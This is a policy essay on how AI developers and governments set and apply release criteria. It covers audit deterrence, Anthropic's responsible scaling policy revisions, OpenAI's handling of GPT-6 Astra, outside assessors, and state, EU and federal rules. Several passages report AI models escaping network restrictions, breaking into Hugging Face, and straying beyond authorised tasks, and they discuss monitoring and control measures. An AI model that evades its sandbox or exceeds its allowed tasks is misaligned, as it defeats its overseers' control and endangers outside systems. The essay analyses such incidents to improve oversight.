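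No combination of these measures will make a score perfectly reliable. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that some distortion is inherent in metrics. It may be enough if gaming the score takes more effort than making the model safe.

### When an audit deters

Whether that happens depends on what a developer expects to gain and lose. Let g be the gain from gaming the test, a the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit detects the gaming, and F the penalty. A developer that cares only about money will be deterred if

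a × d × F > g.

| Chance of an audit | Chance that it detects gaming | Penalty needed for each $1 of gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | $20 |
| 20% | 50% | $10 |
| 50% | 80% | $2.50 |
| 100% | 90% | $1.11 |

If a developer can gain $20 million by gaming a metric to launch a month early, and auditors check one release in five and catch half of the cheats in those they check, the chance of detection is one in ten. The penalty must then exceed $200 million to deter gaming. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter that developer even if auditors caught every cheat. The developer would probably worry more about having to withdraw the model. If withdrawal cost $60 million in lost sales, the law would deter gaming once the overall chance of detection exceeded one in three.

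Auditors will sometimes accuse an honest developer. If they do so in a share f of audits, honest developers also risk the penalty, and the condition becomes a × (d − f) × F > g. With an audit chance of 20%, a detection rate of 50% and false accusations in 10% of audits, the penalty has to be more than 12.5 times the gain instead of 10. Very high penalties also make false accusations more harmful, so it's usually better to spend money on more frequent and more accurate audits.

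Letting outsiders test the released model could raise the chance of detection at little expense. If 20 independent teams each have a 10% chance of noticing that a model is more dangerous than the developer reported, at least one will notice 88% of the time, though only after the model is already in use.

The calculation assumes that the people who decide know the odds and bear the loss. Volkswagen's scandal has cost it more than €30 billion, which would have deterred almost anybody who expected to be caught. A manager who put the chance of being caught at 1% would have expected a loss of about €300 million, and the shareholders would have paid most of it. Requiring a named executive to sign the test report might therefore deter cheating more than a larger fine on the company would.

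### Do hidden tests bring discretion back?

Precise criteria are supposed to let anyone predict and check the outcome. A developer could reasonably object that a secret test prevents this. An official could choose harder tasks for one company than for another, and the public would see only a score.

The objection is strongest when the threshold is also secret, or when the whole framework is secret, as in the United States. If only the questions are hidden, the official has much less discretion. Students know the syllabus, format and pass mark before they sit an exam, and few would say that hiding the questions lets the examiner decide who passes. A testing body could similarly publish the kinds of task, the budget, the cut-off, the results of human testers and the method for drawing tasks from the pool.

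It could also prove afterwards that it hadn't changed the tasks. Before the test, it would publish a cryptographic hash of the task files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Once it retired the tasks, it would release them, and anyone could check that they matched the hash and were as difficult as promised. A public lottery, rather than an official, could choose which tasks each company faced.

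The people who write the pool would still have some discretion. But they would use it before knowing which models would be tested, and their choices would affect all developers alike, so it would be difficult to favour one company. The developer should also be able to challenge a broken task, since secret tests, like public ones, can reject correct answers. An independent reviewer could examine the disputed task without showing it to the developer.

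Retired tasks from biological tests are harder to publish, because they might still help somebody make a weapon. A testing body could instead show them to reviewers with security clearance, including some nominated by the developers. The public would then have to trust those reviewers, so a precise rule would lose some of the openness that made it attractive.

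## How companies apply and revise their own criteria

Companies still decide for themselves whether a model meets their criteria, and they can rewrite the criteria whenever they like. Anthropic and OpenAI have done both since 2025, and have publicly explained enough for outsiders to see where they had to use judgement.

### Stronger safeguards without a crossed threshold

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 includes deployment safeguards, mainly filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and security safeguards, meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025.

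Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require them. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and led the later rewrite of its policy, but he was giving his own views. Nine months after the decision, and after a large randomised trial, he wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

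No test score settled the matter, so someone at Anthropic had to decide how strong the case for low risk needed to be. The company chose caution and gave up relatively little by doing so, because the filters covered a few topics and the model went on sale the same day. The decision therefore doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if caution had meant cancelling the launch.

Eight days earlier, on 14 May, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had taken effect and narrowed the security half of ASL-3. The standard no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it.

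Karnofsky's later account gives the objection some support. He writes that people at Anthropic disagreed about what the standard was for. Some thought it should stop even skilled technical staff with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others interpreted it less strictly, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that version even without its main new security measure, a limit on how much data can leave its network. A company should correct a promise it finds impossible to keep. But Anthropic changed the promise in the same fortnight it had to meet the standard, and outsiders could not tell whether it was fixing a mistake or avoiding a delay.

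### What Anthropic dropped in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gives its reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which appears to be the latest version. It argues that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while the others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

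The policy now lists in separate columns what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more topics. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter. It says a developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause such harm. Making that argument would probably require security close to SL4, a demanding level defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

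Anthropic's recommendations now differ most from version 2.2 in their treatment of insiders. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against malicious employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. In May 2025, it had removed a much milder version of that requirement from its own binding standard.

Three practices replace the old pledge:

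- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals that it will openly grade itself on, and "not hard commitments".
- Risk Reports assess the danger from all of Anthropic's models, including those it uses only internally, and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk.
- Outside experts review some of the Risk Reports. Anthropic requires this only for "highly capable" models but aims to do it earlier.

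In February 2026 Anthropic set a Roadmap goal of finding weaknesses in its filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting ways round the filters. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that had run from April to September. The original wording is still online, so anyone can check that the company did not change the target. But Anthropic itself judged whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", a phrase that is open to interpretation.

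Anthropic has revised the policy four times since version 3.0, on average every 34 days. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons since the previous report. Listing the changes is good practice, but with revisions this frequent, the policy will usually change at least once while a model undergoes two months of testing.

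### Karnofsky's case for weaker promises

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He writes that the aims were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal. METR's first post on the subject even suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if its rivals' progress was dangerous enough, as long as it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

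Karnofsky thinks the escape clause rested on a mistaken assumption that tests would at some point reveal a clear danger, which a company could announce and governments would act on. With ASL-3, Anthropic instead found a wide grey zone, in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but is far from showing that it is high. He expects companies to stay in this zone for a long time. He believes that if Anthropic paused there, the public would think it was raising a false alarm, and its rivals would find it easier to hire and raise money.

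His second argument is that the old policy put pressure on the people assessing the models. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down on its own. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the abilities in question and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it made one.

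He also worries about people obeying only the letter of a policy. When the people carrying out a safety measure think its burden far outweighs its benefit, they may work hard to satisfy the wording but lose interest in the purpose, and they may come to resent safety work in general. Conscientious employees, who usually do most of the compliance work, also have less time for what they consider more important.

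Karnofsky concludes that a company should set targets that are ambitious but achievable. He compares three that Anthropic had under the old policy.

| Target | Could Anthropic reach it? | What happened, according to Karnofsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters that are hard to get round, for a few weapons topics | Yes, with effort | Many departments cooperated, and Anthropic reached a robustness it would not otherwise have had |
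| ASL-3 security | Depends on the interpretation | More staff and effort, but perhaps too much focus on a few prominent measures and too little on routine security |
| Security against states, for the next level up | Not within about two years, short of something like a pause | The goals felt abstract, and staff lost the urgency they had shown for ASL-3 |

In his view, the success with the filters came from everyone at the company knowing that its leaders had publicly set the goal, rather than from the threat of a pause. As a result, anyone who endangered the goal met resistance. Writing a long report on its safeguards to justify ASL-3 also helped Anthropic by exposing weak points in the argument. When staff later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the report.

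Anthropic could have kept the old pledge and used the escape clause when necessary. Karnofsky argues that this would have left staff working from two incompatible plans. He also thinks dropping the pledge at the last minute would have taught other companies that they could scrap such promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

### Does flexibility help or excuse?

Karnofsky accepts the main objection "as far as it goes". A vaguer policy leaves more room for motivated reasoning, and under the new text Anthropic doesn't have to write a good Risk Report or set a demanding Roadmap. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports and shame those with weak ones into improving. That could work for companies that care about their reputation for safety, but one that doesn't could adopt the same kind of policy and comply fully by publishing a thin report every few months.

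In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the new text a plan of action, not a set of commitments. He argues that everything depends on trusting Anthropic, because it can change the contents at any time. He thinks the most important parts are the regular reports and the requirement that major capability advances go before the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the board's members.

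Other critics are more concerned with the promise itself. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, one reader recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, meaning that it bound the company in advance against later temptation. The reader also says employees dismissed warnings that no company could meet the security requirements for ASL-4. In an earlier post with the same main title, thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them and that future agreements between companies and governments will now be harder.

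Anthropic repeatedly writes that it "cannot" commit on its own, but Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* argues that "will not" would be more accurate. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who oversees the policy, told Transformer that if Anthropic stopped training frontier models while others continued, it would have no credibility to talk about the risks. The company still promises to follow its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals.

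Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the revision took Karnofsky a year of effort, but the timing reflects badly on the company. He began pushing for the change in February 2025. Version 2.2 still opened with the pledge three months later, and for most of a year the public read a commitment that Karnofsky, a senior person working full time on the policy, believed was a mistake. The pledge did influence behaviour, as the filters show, but it was much less useful as a forecast of what Anthropic would do in an emergency.

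Suppose a pause would prevent 10 units of harm from a dangerous model and a lighter measure would prevent 4. Under pressure, a company that judges its own model might admit the danger 20% of the time if doing so means a pause, and 80% of the time if it means only the lighter measure.

| Who decides whether the model crossed the threshold | Chance of a correct finding | Expected harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
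| The company, if a finding means a pause | 20% | 2.0 |
| The company, if a finding means a lighter measure | 80% | 3.2 |
| An outsider, if a finding means a pause | 60% | 6.0 |
| An outsider, if a finding means a lighter measure | 60% | 2.4 |

With these invented figures, the lighter consequence prevents more harm when a company judges itself, as Karnofsky argues. The pause is much better when the judge is an outsider with nothing to lose. His argument is therefore a reason not to combine severe consequences with self-assessment, and a company could respond by changing either one.

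Anthropic mostly changed the consequences. Karnofsky explains that it held back on mandatory outside review because a reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could criticise the company unfairly, in ways it could not rebut without revealing secrets. Impartial reviewers are also scarce, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. These difficulties are real, but financial auditors also see their clients' secrets, and companies have found ways to manage that.

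### A doubling that may or may not count

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which it defines as a doubling of the rate. It explains in a footnote that if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, progress is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

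On 5 November 2026 METR published a study based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The threshold is defined more narrowly than that. Anthropic has to compare the current rate with the fastest it saw over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to further acceleration. Two honest people could agree with METR's figure and disagree on every one of those points, so the criterion is less exact than the number two makes it look.

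Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on how Anthropic measured up to its policy. He acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder to check, and argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others copy it.

Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The article is weak evidence, because an AI system wrote it from the headline and introduction of a *Financial Times* story. If it is right, Anthropic made the announcement shortly before selling shares to the public, when bad news is especially unwelcome. That would fit Karnofsky's prediction that a company admits more when an admission has milder consequences, because Anthropic's own plan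 at the research threshold involves ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development and an outside review of its Risk Reports, none of which stops a launch.

Anthropic is also voluntarily delaying its new models by six weeks. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) cites an AFP report that the company will spend the time on calibration before large-scale training. The arrangement runs until January, when the company will review it and may extend it. Amodei said that no incident at Anthropic had prompted the decision. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Roadmap now includes a policy proposal on the speed of AI development, which could eventually give outsiders a standard for judging such a delay.

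### OpenAI decides about Astra

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in force since April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

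GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical in any category. OpenAI announced this in September 2026 in a post called *Path to Astra*.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical in cyber | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | It had been tightening its research systems | Had paused some training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
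| 28 August | | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical in cyber | Limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers |
| 3 September | | Began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests |

The first step resembles Anthropic's decision on ASL-3. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted on a preliminary assessment and said it had taken the same approach with biology in 2025. OpenAI tightened security before it knew whether it had to, which is what a cautious default should achieve.

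The last two steps depended more on judgement. The framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level, but only until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI wrote this requirement, found that Astra had reached the level and decided that its safeguards "sufficiently" minimised the risk. It did all this before the release, which began two days after the announcement. Limiting the most dangerous abilities to a few testers may well have been sensible, but the framework's wording would have allowed a much weaker response.

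OpenAI was also vague about when the largest training run could resume. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company first wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs. It did not specify how much evidence it needed, and ten days later it judged that it had enough evidence.

The same announcement contained a far more precise rule. OpenAI's monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes when a model does something worrying. If an alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Under Kaplow's theory, a rule would suit alerts because they are frequent and similar,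 whereas a company decides about its first Critical model only once.

Even a good rule protects only the cases it covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. This misjudgement about which models needed monitoring mattered more than the content of the rule.

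### A model that no threshold would have stopped

On 20 September a model in training got round OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has since confirmed that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

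The public framework has no capability threshold for that problem. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It lists undermining safeguards only as a research category, for which the company was still developing tests. A team that applied the thresholds literally might have released GPT-6.1 Astra with the same cyber safeguards as its predecessor. Somebody at OpenAI used discretion to stop the release, which is a good recent example of why passing a criterion should not make release automatic. The same discretion lets OpenAI release the model whenever it decides that the model meets its unpublished standard, and outsiders won't be able to check whether it does.

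*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how OpenAI now handles such cases. Development has three stages: research in isolated environments, internal use by employees, and release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring in the first stage, when it knows least about how the model behaves. In later stages it relies more on the model's own alignment. The safeguards before release address a weakness of criteria that apply only to public release, since the Hugging Face attack took place before any release.

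The post is less clear about who decides. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Read literally, this wording would allow a stage review without either body.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the whole framework. It does not appear to have published the new text by early December, so it is running new procedures alongside a document it has described as out of date.

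### If a rival goes first

The rewrite could change a clause about competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI introduced the clause in April 2025, it said it would do this only if it first confirmed that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, checked that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

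The promise to acknowledge an adjustment is the most valuable condition, because anyone can tell whether OpenAI has kept it. The other conditions require OpenAI to know how good a rival's safeguards are. Karnofsky, who has the same problem at Anthropic, writes that it is very hard to find out what safeguards competitors have, and sometimes even what models they have. A company under pressure to launch would have to assess a rival it knows little about, and it would benefit from concluding that the rival's safeguards are weak.

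OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause. Anthropic's version 3.0 has a similar effect, but the company no longer has to wait for a rival to act before departing from the industry recommendations. If it goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in its Risk Reports. OpenAI's clause is better because it is narrower, but only if the company would really announce that it was lowering its requirements.

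### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish what employees say, unless it can establish the point independently |
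| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's publication terms are fairly good. OpenAI may remove confidential information but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said.

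The assessors' access is the weaker part. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

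Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that he had watched assessors negotiate over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three lost their jobs for allegedly sharing information improperly during outside safety work, so they have a grievance, but they also know firsthand how such arrangements work.

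thezvi points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had also asked to study internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example, and the agreed scope leaves them out. That omission matters more because California is suing OpenAI over what the state's attorney general alleges are 80 incidents involving a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would come closer to the release decision, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results influence it.

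Anthropic's arrangements have produced more so far. METR interviewed Anthropic's researchers for the study of the company's pace and has commented on a Risk Report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says METR questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low. That is useful because it separates the quality of the argument from the truth of its conclusion, and a company might prefer to treat the two as one.

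### Google DeepMind's early warnings

After Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed Google DeepMind's early-warning level for cyberattacks in spring 2025, the company judged that the model had not reached the higher critical capability level. It kept the model available and responded to the warning, as it should, by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

Outsiders could do little with the information at the time. Google published the model card, which reports such results, about three weeks after it released the preview. Anthropic published its reasons for ASL-3 on the day it released Opus 4.

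Google's September 2025 revision of its framework extended reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research, more than a year before OpenAI described its three stages. Before a public launch, the appropriate corporate governance body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, for every critical level the model has reached. An outside reader could identify the people responsible for a bad decision from Anthropic's policy, but would struggle to do so from Google's.

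### A procedure for bounded discretion

Companies need some discretion, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows, but discretion without limits looks suspicious, as it does in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. A developer could keep its discretion and limit it with six requirements.

1. Write down the reasons before the release. They should cover what the tests showed, what remained unclear and why the default did or did not apply. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards exposed weak points and later made staff reluctant to loosen the filters. OpenAI should do the same for GPT-6.1 Astra if it releases the model after all, since nobody outside knows what was wrong with it or what would count as a repair.

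2. Name the person who decides. "May be reviewed" is not enough. One person should sign the decision, and a separate body should be able to veto a release but not to order one. The public then knows whom to blame, and the person signing has a reason to ask for better evidence.

3. Record dissent. Anyone who took part in the assessment should be able to attach a signed objection, which goes to the board and the outside reviewer without passing through management. Karnofsky described the pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds only after Anthropic had changed the policy. The board and reviewers could have used that information while the old one was in force.

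4. Let an outsider review the decision as well as the model. The reviewer should check whether the company followed its own criterion, which none of OpenAI's four assessors does. Apollo's right to report a refusal is worth copying, because it makes silence visible without forcing the company to publish secrets.

5. Give notice before loosening a criterion. With 60 days' notice, the change that Anthropic made on 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 13 July, 52 days after it released Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to meet the old security standard, delay the launch, or release the model and openly admit to an exception. Critics would have had two months to argue about whether the old standard was realistic, and Anthropic might have persuaded some of them.

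6. Do not change a criterion while using it to judge a model. The version in force when testing begins should apply until the company has decided. OpenAI seems to have managed this with Astra, perhaps unintentionally, because it announced a rewrite in August but had not published one when it released the model. With a new version every 34 days, Anthropic would need to state in each Risk Report which version it applied to which model.

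The last two requirements should cover only changes that make release easier. In August OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools as soon as it suspected that the model was Critical, and a 60-day wait would have made no sense. Companies and their critics will sometimes disagree about whether a change loosens a criterion or merely clarifies it, as Anthropic and its critics did over insiders. The notice period should apply in those cases too, since delaying a real clarification does little harm.

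A company may also discover, halfway through testing, that its criterion is badly wrong. It can grant an exception for that one model, with published reasons and a named signatory, and wait until after the decision to revise the criterion. An exception is more embarrassing than a quiet revision, and by Karnofsky's own account, embarrassment is much of what made the old policy work.

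## How governments set release criteria

A company can exempt itself from its own release criteria or rewrite them when they are inconvenient, but governments can make that harder. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to publish criteria and follow them, but mostly let the companies decide what the criteria are. The US federal government reviews new models against secret criteria. In September 2026, President Trump also signed a voluntary accord with six companies, which provides for controls and audits but does not specify what a model has to pass.

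### Laws that hold companies to their own criteria

California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk precisely, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fall into one of a few categories, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so the law covers much smaller disasters.

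The legislature was far less specific about how a company should account for that harm when deciding whether to release a model. A large developer has to describe how it sets its capability thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews both before deployment, but the law contains no threshold, test or cut-off. A company could probably comply by publishing something close to version (a), "no release if cyber risk is unacceptable".

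| Law | What it defines closely | What it leaves to the company | Who interprets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Which developers it covers, the size of the harm, deadlines for reporting incidents | Thresholds, tests, cut-offs and when to hold a model back | The company first, then the attorney general and the courts |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | Much the same | The company first, then a new state office and the attorney general |
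| EU AI Act and code of practice | Four risks that every signatory must assess, and the steps of the assessment | The risk tiers, the tests and which tiers are acceptable | The company first, then the European Commission and the EU courts |

California also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public therefore gets an explanation after the change rather than advance notice, and a company could still loosen a criterion a week before a launch, much as Anthropic did in May 2025.

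New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in 2025 that would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That wording is nearly as vague as version (a), but a court would have decided what it meant. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the clause and brought the law close to California's. The clause was the only part that would have limited a release regardless of the company's own framework. Under the delegation model, a developer with a strong bias should face this kind of limit.

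Illinois's Senate Bill 315 follows the same approach and adds independent audits. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran the 50 hacking tasks it promised, but if the company's framework refers only to "material uplift", the auditor can do little more than confirm that the company considered it.

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk is very broad and includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code of practice narrows it to four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer sets measurable tiers, decides which are acceptable, allows a safety margin, and commits not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. The code does not fix the size of the margin, but the developer must send its reasoning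 to the Commission, which can demand changes and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw the model.

The European penalties are also much larger. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. A fine of that size would deter the developer in the earlier audit example, unlike California's maximum fine.

*Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in November 2026 with contributors from GovAI and elsewhere, defends California's decision to leave the content open. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. The study lists questions California still has to settle as it implements the law, including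 which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort through incident reports.

The level of detail probably matters most, because companies will copy whatever the state accepts in the first year. The evidence will also be hard to use if every company measures something different. California could require a common format without choosing any cut-off. It could ask each developer to report its own budget, number of attempts, elicitation effort and method of counting cheating.

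### A federal review with secret criteria

The federal approach began with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order's text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to select. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

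The order fixes only one of the six parts of a criterion, the decider. The harm is implied, and the capability, test and cut-off are classified. The consequence is incomplete, because the order sets how long the government has access but not what happens if officials dislike what they find, or how long a model may stay with trusted partners before the public gets it. One clause rules out using the section to create mandatory licensing, and another rules out any right that a company could enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary review could miss models if major developers decline to take part or officials draw the criteria too narrowly.

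A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Four days later Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The group sued on 1 September, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Within two weeks the government released the first 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, as screenshots in Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, show. At the end of October it refused to release the main documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework does not appear to have become public by early December.

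The refusal came with an index of 30 withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. It gives away more than the blacked-out pages did:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Seven pages leave little room for test tasks, so much of the text is probably procedure, which the government could publish with less risk.
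- A draft of the executive order from May is the only record the government offers on its legal authority for the framework. It withheld this too.
- The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a model before its release. The first dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were already approving customers before they had finished the document that was supposed to govern the process.
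- The government says the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists. If so, companies probably propose their own customers and officials approve them, and an organisation that is not already a customer of a large developer may have no way in.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the question of political influence

During those weeks the government intervened in at least two releases. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days (other accounts give 18), and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages over two weeks. About 100 organisations have been approved for early access under unpublished criteria. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, but doesn't give the government's evidence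 or reasons.

An export-control order is compulsory, which makes it harder to believe that submitting models for review is voluntary. A developer deciding whether to submit its next model knows that officials have already switched off a competitor's. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the cybersecurity order as voluntary in form but "with mandatory implications". De Mooy thinks companies have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

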